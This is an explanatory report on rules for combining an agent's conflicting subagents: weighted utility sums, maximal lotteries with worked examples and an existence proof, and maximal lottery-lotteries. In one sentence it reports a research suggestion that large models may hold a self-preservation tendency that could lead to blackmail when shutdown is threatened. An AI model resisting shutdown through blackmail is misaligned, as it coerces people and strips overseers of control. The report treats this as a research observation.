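# Maximal lotteries, Nash bargaining and geometric rationality as rules for combining an agent's subagents

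## What are internal subagents, and why do they need a rule for combining their wishes?

A subagent is a part of an agent that has fairly consistent goals of its own. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers use the idea to describe agents that want incompatible things, such as a person who wants to finish a report tonight but also wants to sleep, or an AI system whose training has given it conflicting tendencies. The whole agent, or composite agent, still has to do one thing at a time, so it needs a rule for combining its subagents' wishes. Two agents with identical subagents can act quite differently if their rules differ.

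Most of the candidate rules come from economics and were designed for groups of people. Randomized majority rules, of which the maximal lottery is the main one, hold a vote among the subagents and use chance to settle what the vote leaves open. Bargaining rules aim for a compromise that benefits every subagent. The best known is the solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of agents, built on it in 2022 with a proposal called geometric rationality. The older and simpler alternative to both families is to add up the subagents' utilities.

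### One agent, several goals

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, describes the mind as made up of agents that can conflict. The section *Conflict* gives the example of a child playing with blocks. An agent called Builder adds to the tower, an agent called Wrecker knocks it down, and the two can disagree about whether the tower is high enough yet. Both work under a higher agent, Play-with-Blocks, which competes with agents such as Play-with-Dolls. At a higher level, Play competes with Eat and Sleep. Minsky considers letting Wrecker decide, since Wrecker set Builder to work, but thinks that in a realistic mind many other agencies would take part in the decision. Nygren's *Glossary of Terms*, a list of definitions from the book, includes Minsky's Principle of Non-Compromise, which states that the longer an agent's subordinates stay in conflict,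 the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors. So if Builder and Wrecker cannot settle their dispute, the child stops playing and goes to eat.

Minsky's agents are very small, though. Singh, in *Examining the Society of Mind*, compares each one to a subroutine in a computer program and warns against picturing them as a human community. The rules in this report need subagents that have preferences between gambles, which a subroutine hardly has.

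In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed coalitional agency, a theory with larger subagents. They are clusters of beliefs and goals that are roughly consistent within themselves, and they compete and cooperate inside one agent. The more consistency one demands, the smaller the clusters, which range from someone's beliefs and desires about a single object to a whole ideology. Ngo wants to fill a gap in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats an agent's goals as predictions which the agent acts to make true. As Ngo understands it, active inference has no way to model strategic conflict between the goals inside one agent, even though the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal. Ngo also wants one theory that holds at every scale, from parts of a person up to companies and countries. *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo's earlier statement of the idea, gives the example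 of the United States, a coalition of states that balances their rights against central power. It also makes the strong assumption that goals pursue their own interests with some awareness of their situation. Ngo concedes that this is speculative for AI systems, and less plausible the smaller the subagent.

One reader of the 2025 proposal doubted that the scales are so alike. Evolution selects whole organisms, so the parts of one body live or die together and gain by cooperating, while members of a community can prosper at each other's expense. The reader also pointed out that developers mostly train language models singly, which similarly favours the single model as a unit. This is a fair reason not to assume that a rule suited to parliaments suits minds, but the parts of a mind can still conflict. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in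 Deep Neural Networks*, observe that people act as one agent while holding conflicting drives. They suggest that large models also contain competing tendencies, such as one towards self-preservation that could lead to blackmail when someone threatens to shut the model down.

### Options, lotteries, utilities and weights

Suppose the composite agent chooses from a finite list of options a, b, c, and so on. A lottery p is a probability distribution over the options, where p(a) is the chance of getting a. Each subagent i has a utility function uᵢ, which assigns a number to every option. The subagent values a lottery at its expected utility, which is the sum of p(a) × uᵢ(a) over all options. Each subagent also has a weight wᵢ, its share of influence, and the weights sum to 1. *Voting Theory Introduction* (Garrabrant, 2022) describes elections in the same terms, as taking a distribution over utility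 functions and returning a distribution over candidates. Only the proportions of voters matter in that setup, so a subagent with weight 0.3 is like a bloc with 30% of the voters.

A subagent's preferences don't determine the scale or zero point of its utility function. If v = αu + β, with α any positive number and β any number, then u and v describe exactly the same preferences. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way, and they agree about which of two days was hotter. So without a common scale, we can't tell whether an option with utility 0.8 for one subagent matters more than an option with utility 0.6 for another.

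The reason lies in how the numbers arise. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices maximize the expected value of some utility function if its preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a version that goes roughly as follows:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
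- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: if p is better than q, mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both never reverses that preference.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of them is worse.

In their example of the construction, a subagent likes bananas best, strawberries second and coconuts least. Bananas get utility 1 and coconuts 0. The subagent then chooses between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. If it is indifferent when s = 0.7, a strawberry has utility 0.7. Continuity guarantees that such an s exists, and independence lets the gamble replace the strawberry in any larger lottery. Starting from a different pair of fruits would give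 different numbers with the same relative spacing, so the scale and zero point are arbitrary.

Hänni (2023) stresses in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* that the result concerns only behaviour. An agent can satisfy it without calculating utilities or having any concept of them, which makes the result easier to apply when the agent is a cluster of drives.

According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not require completeness, since an agent may have no view about some comparisons. Most decision theorists then require only that one could fill the gaps without violating the other axioms. The dispute over independence matters more here, because Garrabrant rejects that axiom.

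### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi applied the axioms to a group. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that each member satisfies them, that the group as a whole satisfies them too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. From this it follows that the group's utility function U is a weighted sum of the members':

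U = c₀ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Two subagents, Alice and Bob, divide some fruit, and each cares only about their own share. Both like bananas best (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). An apple has utility a for Alice, and a strawberry has utility s for Bob. The composite's utility is 1 when both have bananas and 0 when both have coconuts. We need to find x, its utility when Alice has an apple and Bob has a strawberry.

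In one coin flip, heads gives Alice her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In a second, heads gives Alice her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Alice a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Each of them has the same chances in both flips, so both are indifferent between the flips, and the composite must be indifferent too. The first flip is worth x/2 to the composite. To value the second, we can use the fact that when Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the composite follows Alice's preferences, because only she has a stake. An apple for Alice and a coconut for Bob is then worth a × w, where w is the composite's utility for a banana for Alice and a coconut for Bob. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Alice and a strawberry for Bob is worth s × v, where v is the composite's utility for a coconut for Alice and a banana for Bob. The second flip is therefore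 worth (aw + sv)/2. Since the two flips are equally good, x = aw + sv, which is a weighted sum of a and s.

Harsanyi's indifference condition allows perverse results. Hänni points out that a composite that minimizes the sum of its subagents' utilities also satisfies it. Ruling out negative coefficients requires a slightly stronger assumption, that whenever every subagent finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the composite.

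The theorem doesn't fix the size of the coefficients. Doubling the numbers in Alice's utility function has the same effect on the sum as doubling her coefficient, so a coefficient measures influence only after someone has chosen the scales of the utility functions. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2018) add in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that economists generally present the theorem for a single profile, meaning one fixed set of utility functions. If a subagent's goals change, the theorem gives no reason to keep the old coefficients. Hänni raises a different doubt about minds, which is that a person may well have preferences that they do not hold on behalf of any subagent.

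### Two subagents and a cake

Still, for anyone who accepts the axioms, the weighted sum is the default. Ngo's objection to it uses a cake. Alice and Bob each have utility equal to the amount of cake they get. If Alice's share is x and her weight is w, the composite's utility is

wx + (1 − w)(1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)x

This is a straight line in x. It slopes upward when w is above one half, so Alice gets the whole cake, and downward when w is below one half, so Bob gets it. At exactly one half the line is flat and the composite is indifferent between all divisions, so the slightest outside incentive can lead it to give one person the entire cake. No choice of w makes the composite prefer an even split. A coin toss would be fair beforehand, but a composite that obeys the axioms cannot prefer the toss to both of its possible results, because the toss's expected utility is only their average.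 Whoever loses the toss also has an incentive to back out. Ngo concludes that a weighted sum provides no way to respect both interests once the two have merged.

A commenter replied that this misjudges what linear utility means. If Alice's utility is linear in cake, she will give up a steady supply for an even chance of slightly more than twice as much. Suppose a budget buys twelve cakes for one of them or ten for the other, and a coin flip decides each time which of them is cheaper to supply. Splitting the money gives Alice six cakes or five, an average of 5.5. Spending it all on whoever is cheaper to supply gives her twelve or none, an average of 6, and the same goes for Bob. Both should therefore want indifference about which of them gets the cake. The commenter added that with diminishing returns the weighted sum does divide the cake. If utility is the square root of the amount, equal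 weights give an even split, and a weight of 0.6 gives Alice about 69%.

Another commenter argued more generally that merging agents should want an outcome on the Pareto frontier, where neither can gain without the other losing, and that every point on that frontier maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. The cake is awkward only because its frontier is flat, so the weights that allow an even split also allow every other division.

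Ngo accepted the first commenter's points but changed his objection. The fair deal works if the subagents are honest about how many resources it takes to supply them and keep to the bargain after learning that no more cake is coming. Real subagents have reasons to do neither, and building one consistent merged agent may mean trusting one party with power over the other. This objection seems right but limited. The cake example shows that a weighted sum cannot express a preference for sharing as such, and that its fairness can depend on averages that a losing subagent may not survive to benefit from, but it does not show that adding utilities is irrational.

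One can also keep the weighted sum without requiring the composite to always take the top-scoring option. Lee and colleagues model each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and define its utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. They choose the logarithm because language models are trained to maximize the log-probability of text. The composite takes the weighted sum of these utilities and converts it back into probabilities. The result is a weighted geometric mean of the subagents' distributions, rescaled to sum to 1.

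Lee and colleagues then ask whether each subagent expects more utility under the combined distribution than under its own. With only two outcomes, one subagent cannot gain unless the other loses. With three or more, all of them can gain if the composite takes a geometric mean of their distributions, but never if it takes an ordinary average. For example, one subagent might give three outcomes probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, while another gives them 90%, 2% and 8%. With equal weights, the geometric mean is about 91.8%, 4.1% and 4.1%, and it raises each subagent's expected utility from −0.375 to −0.360. The ordinary average is 90%, 5% and 5%, and it lowers both to −0.417, so the rule alone determines whether these two subagents gain or lose. But Lee and colleagues also construct groups in which no set of positive weights lets every subagent gain.

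### Why not simply vote?

Voting looks like an easy way to avoid the trouble with scales, because a ranking has none. Ngo favours it for values for another reason: events eventually prove a prediction right or wrong, but nothing comparable settles a disagreement about goals. The natural standard is the Condorcet winner, an option that a weighted majority prefers to each other option in pairwise comparison. Sometimes there is none. Consider a person's evening, with three subagents of equal weight:

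| Subagent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | work | exercise | sleep |
| Health | exercise | sleep | work |
| Comfort | sleep | work | exercise |

Ambition and Comfort prefer work to exercise, Ambition and Health prefer exercise to sleep, and Health and Comfort prefer sleep to work. Each option loses to another by two thirds to one third, a majority margin of 1/3, so the composite's preferences are cyclic, even though each subagent's are transitive. Changing the weights doesn't break the cycle as long as each stays below one half. If the person settles the evening by successive votes, the option introduced last wins. If the first vote is between work and exercise, work wins and then loses to sleep. If it is between exercise and sleep, exercise wins and then loses to work.

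Voting theorists have devised many methods for such cases. Garrabrant notes that they differ only when there is no Condorcet winner. Under those that always pick a single winner, a voter can sometimes make a favourite lose by voting for it. Rankings also leave out how strong each preference is, so Comfort's mild preference for work over exercise cancels Health's desperate need to go for a run.

Under maximal lotteries, the composite agent adopts a lottery over options that no other lottery beats. To compare two lotteries, it draws one option from each and the subagents vote between the two. Maximal lottery-lotteries apply the same test to probability distributions over lotteries. The composite draws one lottery from each distribution, and each subagent votes for the one that gives it higher expected utility, so strength of preference matters. The Nash solution is the feasible outcome that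 maximizes the weighted product of the subagents' gains over what they would get if bargaining failed. Geometric rationality ranks lotteries by the weighted geometric mean of the subagents' expected utilities.

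## How does a maximal lottery decide, and why does one always exist?

In 1965 the French mathematician Germain Kreweras suggested a way round cyclic majorities. Even when every option loses a majority vote to some other option, there is a lottery over the options that none of them beats. Peter Fishburn, an American decision theorist, arrived at the idea independently and studied it in more detail. *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (Fishburn, 1984) describes a rule that uses pairwise votes to construct a lottery that society likes at least as well as every other lottery, then draws the winner from it. Researchers in other fields have rediscovered the rule several times since, under names such as the "game theory method" in work on elections and the "von Neumann winner" in machine learning (Brandt, 2022, *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*).

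### From majority margins to a lottery

Suppose the subagents who disagree about the evening now have unequal weights, with Ambition at 1/3, Health at 1/4 and Comfort at 5/12. This matches an example in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandt, 2022), in which four of twelve voters rank the options a, b, c, three rank them b, c, a, and five rank them c, a, b. Here a is work, b is exercise and c is sleep.

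The composite agent first works out the majority margins. Nine of the twelve voters prefer work to exercise and three prefer exercise, so the margin is 9/12 − 3/12 = 1/2. Exercise beats sleep by 1/6, and sleep beats work by 1/3. The margins form a matrix:

| | against work | against exercise | against sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0 | 1/2 | −1/3 |
| Exercise | −1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Sleep | 1/3 | −1/6 | 0 |

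We can also read this table as the payoffs of a game. Two players each name an option at the same time. The row player's payoff is the table entry for that pair of options, and the column player's payoff is the same number with the opposite sign, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric. Swapping the two options only changes the sign of the margin, so neither player has an advantage. The game resembles rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. Rivest and Shen, in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, treat the players as two rival voting systems. Each system picks a winner from the same ballots and scores a point for every voter who prefers its winner to the other's.

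A player who always names sleep will lose to an opponent who names exercise, and every other fixed choice has the same weakness. The remedy is a mixed strategy, which is simply a lottery over the options. If the row player uses lottery p and the column player uses lottery q, the row player's average payoff is the sum, over every pair of options x and y, of

p(x) × q(y) × (majority margin of x over y)

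Lottery p beats q if this average is positive, and p is maximal if the average is never negative, whatever q is. It is enough to check p against each single option, since its payoff against a lottery is just a weighted average of its payoffs against the options in that lottery. For the evening, this gives three conditions:

- Against work: −p(exercise)/2 + p(sleep)/3 ≥ 0
- Against exercise: p(work)/2 − p(sleep)/6 ≥ 0
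- Against sleep: −p(work)/3 + p(exercise)/6 ≥ 0

By the last condition, exercise must be at least twice as likely as work. By the second, work must be at least a third as likely as sleep, and by the first, sleep must be at least one and a half times as likely as exercise. Putting these together, p(exercise) ≥ 2p(work) ≥ (2/3)p(sleep) ≥ p(exercise). The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all of its terms are equal. Exercise is therefore exactly twice as likely as work and sleep exactly three times as likely. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the only maximal lottery is 1/6 work, 1/3 exercise and 1/2 sleep. As a check:

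- Against work: 1/3 × (−1/2) + 1/2 × 1/3 = 0
- Against exercise: 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/2 × (−1/6) = 0
- Against sleep: 1/6 × (−1/3) + 1/3 × 1/6 = 0

This lottery ties with every rival. An even lottery over the three options loses to work by an average margin of 1/18.

In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Sleep gets 1/2 because work beats exercise by 1/2. Work gets 1/6, half as much as exercise, even though the subagents that rank work first have more total weight than those that rank exercise first. Random dictatorship, a simpler rule that picks one subagent at random by weight and chooses that subagent's favourite option, would give work 1/3, exercise 1/4 and sleep 5/12.

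With more options the shortcut above no longer works, but the conditions are still linear inequalities, one for each option, so finding a lottery that satisfies them is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. The last step is to draw an option from the lottery. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, point out that one can also treat the probabilities as shares of time or money. The person would then work on one evening in six, exercise on two and sleep on three. They think randomization suits frequent, low-stakes decisions better than rare and important ones, where the law of large numbers doesn't help a voter who dislikes risk. This makes maximal lotteries less suitable for an agent that faces an irreversible choice.

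A composite agent could also approximate a maximal lottery without solving any equations. Brandt describes an urn of many balls, each labelled with an option. In each round, a random voter draws two balls, relabels the one with the less preferred option to match the other, and puts both back. Occasionally a random ball gets a random label, because otherwise a single option would eventually fill the urn. If there are enough balls and these mutations are rare enough, the mixture in the urn stays close to a maximal lottery most of the time, whatever it was at the start. For subagents, one would choose the voter in each round with probability proportional to its weight. No part of the agent would need to know the margins, which makes the rule somewhat more plausible as a description of a mind.

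In *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections*, Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) sampled repeatedly from a maximal lottery and gave each draw equal probability. They proved that enough draws can produce a lottery to which at most a fraction 1/2 + ε of voters, on average, prefer any given rival. The number of draws needed grows with 1/ε² but doesn't depend on how many options or voters there are.

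### The existence proof

The existence of a maximal lottery follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem guarantees that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves has a value v: the row player has a mixed strategy that secures at least v on average, and the column player has one that concedes at most v. Brandl (2018), in *Zero-Sum Games in Social Choice and Game Theory*, illustrates it with an asymmetric game. The column player chooses left or right, and the row player chooses top, middle or bottom. Top gives the row player 0 against left and 1 against right, middle gives 2 and 0, and bottom gives 1 and −1. By playing top two thirds of the time and middle one third, the row player gets 2/3 on average against either column. By playing left one third of the time and right two thirds, the column player keeps that average to at most 2/3. The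 value of this game is therefore 2/3.

In the game of majority margins, the value has to be zero:

1. Suppose some lottery secures the row player an average of at least v. The game is symmetric, so the column player can use the same lottery and secure at least v too.
2. The two payoffs always sum to zero. If both players can secure v at once, 2v cannot be more than zero, so v is not positive.
3. The column player has a lottery that concedes at most v, and so secures at least −v. By symmetry the row player can use it to secure −v too. Then −2v cannot be more than zero, so v is not negative.
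4. Hence v = 0, and the row player has a lottery whose average payoff is at least zero against every other lottery. This is a maximal lottery.

The proof does not assume that "beats" is a transitive relation between lotteries. Lotteries can still beat one another in a cycle, which raises questions about the composite's coherence, but at least one lottery is always unbeaten. Brandl and colleagues note that maximal lotteries also remain well defined when individual voters have gaps or cycles in their own preferences, which could be useful if some subagents are less consistent than others. The proof does require a finite list of options.

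The maximal lottery is unbeaten, but another rule can still beat a given opponent by more. Rivest and Shen compared the maximal lottery with plurality rule, which elects the candidate with the most first choices, in 10,000 simulated elections with five candidates and 100 voters each. On average, the share of voters who preferred the maximal lottery's winner was 3.0 percentage points larger than the share who preferred plurality's. For a deterministic variant, which elects whichever candidate has the highest probability in the maximal lottery, the difference was 3.2 points. But no deterministic rule can match the maximal lottery's guarantee, because in a cycle some other option beats whatever the rule picks.

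There can be more than one maximal lottery. If two subagents of equal weight rank the options in opposite orders, all the margins are zero and every lottery is maximal. Rivest and Shen propose breaking such ties by choosing the maximal lottery with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, which here gives every option the same chance. But Brandl and colleagues show that only a negligible fraction of profiles have more than one maximal lottery. With an odd number of equally weighted voters, none of them indifferent between any two options, the maximal lottery is always unique. An even number often gives a unique lottery too, as in the profile of twelve. As long as no subagent is indifferent between any two options, an arbitrarily small change in the weights can remove a tie.

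### Condorcet winners, clones and mergers

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. For example, if exercise beat both work and sleep, any lottery that gave work or sleep some probability would lose to exercise on average, so only exercise for certain would be unbeaten. An option that loses to every other option gets probability zero, as does any option that all the subagents like less than some alternative.

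How often the composite would have to randomize depends on its subagents. Brandl and colleagues cite evidence that most political elections have a Condorcet winner. In simulations with 15 voters whose preferences followed a spatial pattern common in political science, the share of profiles with a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three options to 59% with 50. Under several assumptions about voters, maximal lotteries gave positive probability to fewer than four options on average, even when there were 30. But Brandt reports that about half the options get positive probability when the margins themselves are random. Nobody knows which of these patterns a mind's subagents would resemble.

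Clones are options that are next to each other in every subagent's ranking. Suppose exercise is split into two clones, running and swimming. Both have the same margins against work and sleep, so the game splits into a choice among the three activities and a smaller choice between kinds of exercise. Under a maximal lottery, work keeps its probability of 1/6 and sleep its 1/2, while running and swimming share the 1/3 that exercise had. If Ambition and Comfort prefer running while Health prefers swimming, running beats swimming and gets the whole 1/3. Brandl and colleagues call this property composition-consistency. Random dictatorship lacks it. Only Health ranks exercise first, so swimming would get the full 1/4 that exercise had, even though subagents with three quarters of the weight prefer running.

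This property matters more for a mind than for an election, because an agent has no official list of candidates to fix how finely it should divide its options. It would be odd if someone became more likely to exercise just by thinking of a second route to run.

Population-consistency requires that if two separate electorates would both choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they merge. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because the margins of the merged electorate are a weighted average of the margins in the two parts, so a lottery with no negative payoff in either part has none in the whole. For a composite agent, this means that if two coalitions of subagents would each settle on the same lottery alone, they would also settle on it together.

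In 1978 Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved that no deterministic rule that always picks a Condorcet winner can also satisfy population-consistency. Brandl and colleagues proved that population-consistency and composition-consistency are also incompatible for deterministic rules. Among rules that use lotteries, they proved that only the rule that returns the maximal lotteries satisfies both. For this result, they assume that the rule responds continuously to changes in the electorate, follows a unanimous vote between two options, treats any mixture of two acceptable lotteries as acceptable, and returns a single lottery except in negligibly few profiles.

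The proof begins with two options, where the axioms force majority rule. Suppose some other rule satisfied the axioms but sometimes chose a lottery that wasn't maximal. Then it would have to return the same even lottery over two or more options throughout a region of profiles surrounding the one in which every ranking is equally common. But close to that central profile, the rule also has to choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. It would therefore have to return two different lotteries at every profile in part of the region, which the background assumptions rule out.

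The original theorem describes an electorate only by the fraction of voters with each ranking. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) proved it for electorates with a definite number of voters and made it somewhat stronger by requiring a weaker form of continuity and allowing irrational probabilities. A second version of their theorem replaces composition-consistency with the conditions that clones must not affect the probabilities of other options and that a Condorcet winner, even one that only ties with some rivals, must be among the acceptable choices. This version applies only to rules that can be described with rational probabilities. They also found that the main theorem needs an infinite supply of possible options. With a finite supply of four or more, other rules satisfy the axioms too, though their choices are still approximately maximal.

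Weighted subagents fit the older model better, because a weight is already a fraction, but the new proof shows that the result doesn't depend on that model. The result is a strong argument for maximal lotteries for someone who wants a composite to decide by its subagents' rankings. It has less force for anyone who thinks strength of preference should count, because the theorem only covers rules that take rankings as input.

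Maximal lotteries can also, awkwardly, make an option less likely when it gains support, as Rivest and Shen acknowledge. Take eleven subagents of equal weight. Three rank the options a, b, c, three rank them b, c, a, four rank them c, a, b, and one ranks them b, a, c. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by a margin of 3/11, so every option has probability 1/3. If the last subagent then moves a above b, the margin of a over b rises to 5/11 and the other margins stay the same. The probabilities of a and b both fall to 3/11, and the probability of c rises to 5/11.

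### The size of a majority or only its direction

Kreweras's version of the rule ignores the size of the majorities. It replaces every positive margin with 1 and every negative margin with −1 before solving the game. One lottery then beats another if its draws win more of the pairwise votes, whereas in the version above the margins have to favor it on average. Fishburn's definition covers both versions and many in between.

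Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, give an example with five voters. Two rank the options a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, a, b. So a beats b by 1 vote, b beats c by 3 and c beats a by 1. If only the direction of each majority matters, each option gets probability 1/3. If the size of the margins also matters, a gets 3/5 and the others get 1/5 each. If the margins were cubed, option a would get 27/29. In the example of the person's evening, the version that uses only direction would give each activity 1/3 as long as every weight was below one half.

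A rule that ignores the size of majorities needs less information, but it can produce a lottery that every voter would like to swap for another. In one profile with nine options and five voters, the majorities are so symmetrical that any rule that uses only their direction and treats all options alike must give each option probability 1/9. Yet moving all the probability from three of the options to three others can make every voter better off, whatever utilities lie behind the rankings, because each voter ranks each option that loses probability directly below one that gains it. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker proved that, of all the versions Fishburn's definition covers, only the one that uses the unmodified margins always avoids such lotteries. In their simulations, it also randomized less than the version that uses only direction. These are good reasons to prefer it for a composite agent,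 and the characterization theorem singles out the same version.

### Voting on single draws

The size of a majority depends on the total weight of the subagents who hold a preference, not on how strongly they hold it. Because the subagents vote only between single draws, each one in effect supports whichever lottery is more likely to give it the better draw.

Suppose Ambition ranks work above exercise and exercise above sleep, and has to compare two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of work or sleep. The second gives exercise with probability 2/3 and sleep with probability 1/3. The first lottery produces the better draw half the time, whenever it yields work. The second produces the better draw one third of the time, when it yields exercise and the first yields sleep. Both yield sleep the remaining sixth of the time. Ambition's votes therefore favour the first lottery on average.

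Suppose work has utility 1 for Ambition and sleep has utility 0. If exercise has utility 0.9, the first lottery is worth 0.5 to Ambition and the second 0.6, so an expected-utility maximizer would choose the second. If exercise has utility 0.1, the first is still worth 0.5 but the second only about 0.07. Ambition votes the same way in both cases. The difference in utility would count only if the subagents voted on the lotteries themselves, as they do under maximal lottery-lotteries.

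## What happens when strength of preference enters the majority vote?

Garrabrant gives an example in which a maximal lottery chooses badly because it ignores strength of preference. Three voters each want to be leader, and each gets utility 1 from leading and 0 from having either of the others lead. A fourth option, anarchy, gives every voter a small utility ε, less than 1/3. In a vote between anarchy and any one leader, the two voters who would not lead prefer anarchy, so anarchy is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. But all three voters would prefer picking a leader at random, which would give each an expected utility of 1/3.

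No rule that uses only rankings can reliably get this right, because the voters would rank the options in the same way if anarchy gave each of them 1 − ε, and then anarchy would be the sensible choice. Utilities describe choices between gambles, so a voter who prefers anarchy to a one-in-three chance of power has an ε above 1/3. This answers one reader's objection that a rival's rule might be terrible enough to justify that preference.

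The same can happen inside one agent. Three subagents might each want the whole weekend for their own project but slightly prefer watching television to working on someone else's. Television would then win every pairwise vote, and the person would watch it all weekend, although every subagent would rather draw straws to choose a project.

### Voting on lotteries

In 2022 Garrabrant proposed letting the voters compare lotteries before anyone draws an option from them. Suppose the composite agent draws a lottery p from a lottery-lottery M (a probability distribution over lotteries) and a lottery q from a rival N, and the subagents vote by expected utility. The average majority margin is

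f(M, N) = the average, over draws of p and q, of the sum of wᵢ × sign(uᵢ(p) − uᵢ(q))

where the sign is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for a tie. M is a maximal lottery-lottery if f(M, N) is never negative, whatever N is. The composite then draws a lottery from M, and finally an option from that lottery.

Both levels of chance matter. If the subagents voted only after the composite had drawn an option from each lottery, the rule would be the ordinary maximal lottery, and anarchy would win. If the composite looked for a single lottery that no majority would reject, it would often find none. A reader found this problem in the anarchy example, where the even split between the three leaders loses by two to one to a lottery that gives the first two voters a 50% chance each. That lottery loses to one with chances of 0%, 60% and 40%, which loses to one with chances of 50%,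 0% and 50%, and so on without end.

A maximal lottery-lottery gets round this cycle by randomizing over the unequal splits. In *Open Problem in Voting Theory* (Garrabrant, 2022), Garrabrant compares the rule to Colonel Blotto, an old game in which two officers each divide the same amount of resources between several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. The voters correspond to the battlefields, and the expected utilities to the resources. In the anarchy example, a lottery over leaders divides one unit of utility between three voters, so we can use a known solution for three battlefields. The composite picks the split at random, in such a way that each voter's chance of leading is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2/3, while the three chances always sum to 1. (One method is to pick a random point on a sphere, project it straight down onto the disc inscribed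 in an equilateral triangle, and make the chances proportional to its distances from the three sides.)

No rival lottery can beat this, because a voter who gets expected utility u from the rival prefers it with probability at most u/(2/3), or 1.5u. The three voters' utilities sum to at most 1 under any lottery, and adding some anarchy only lowers the sum, so the rival gets at most 1.5 of the three votes on average. Each voter's chance of leading averages 1/3 and anarchy never happens, as Garrabrant intended.

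### Two new criteria

Garrabrant defends the rule with two criteria that apply only when voters can compare gambles. One of them, lottery independence, requires that adding a gamble over existing options as a new option should not change the final probability of any original option. Ordinary maximal lotteries violate it. Suppose we add "a leader picked at random" to the anarchy example. It beats anarchy unanimously and each leader by two to one, so it becomes the Condorcet winner. The probability of anarchy falls from one to zero, even though the new option only randomizes among existing ones. The criterion extends the idea of clones, since the new option works like a clone of a leader whom chance picks afterwards. Maximal lottery-lotteries satisfy it when they exist, because every gamble is already in the vote.

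The lottery Condorcet criterion requires the rule to choose an option with certainty if that option would beat every lottery over the options in a majority vote. This is weaker than the usual Condorcet criterion, because an option has to beat more rivals to qualify. In Garrabrant's example, anarchy qualifies under the usual criterion but not under this one, because it loses to a random choice of leader. If anarchy were worth more than 1/2 to each voter, it would qualify under both, since no lottery over leaders can give two voters more than 1/2 each.

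Garrabrant first conjectured that maximal lottery-lotteries are the only rule to satisfy these two criteria along with population-consistency, but later doubted it. If two groups of subagents separately reach the same lottery-lottery, they also reach it together. But they might reach the same final probabilities through different lottery-lotteries, and then the combined group isn't guaranteed to reach those probabilities. Maximal lottery-lotteries therefore have much weaker theoretical support than ordinary maximal lotteries, which have a proven characterization.

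### What the vote still ignores

Strength of preference affects which lotteries a subagent votes for, but not how much its vote counts. Multiplying all of a subagent's utilities by ten changes nothing, which is convenient because the composite needs no common scale for its subagents' utilities. But it also means the rule is still majoritarian. As one reader pointed out, if 51% of voters share a favourite, they can make it win with certainty, however much the other 49% dislike it.

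The rule can even repeat the mistake it was meant to fix. Suppose anarchy is worth 0.4 to each voter, so that all three prefer it to a random leader. Two voters can still do better by sharing the leadership, with a 50% chance each, so anarchy for certain loses to that lottery by two to one. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the composite can use only the four options and even mixes of two of them. A maximal lottery-lottery then has these probabilities:

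- 3/7 for an even mix of two leaders, with each pair equally likely
- 3/7 for an even mix of one leader and anarchy, with each leader equally likely
- 1/7 for anarchy for certain

Overall, anarchy has probability 5/14 and each leader 3/14. Each voter's expected utility is 3/14 + 0.4 × 5/14 = 5/14, or about 0.36, so all three would prefer certain anarchy, which was available and gives each of them 0.4. Allowing a finer range of lotteries doesn't help, because a maximal lottery-lottery can never choose anarchy for certain as long as two voters both prefer some other lottery. This seems a serious fault in a rule whose main appeal was that it improved on maximal lotteries for every voter.

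### Existence on a finite list

If the composite considers only a finite list of lotteries, the existence proof for maximal lotteries still works. The players now name lotteries from the list rather than single options, so the unbeaten mixed strategy is a lottery over lotteries, or lottery-lottery.

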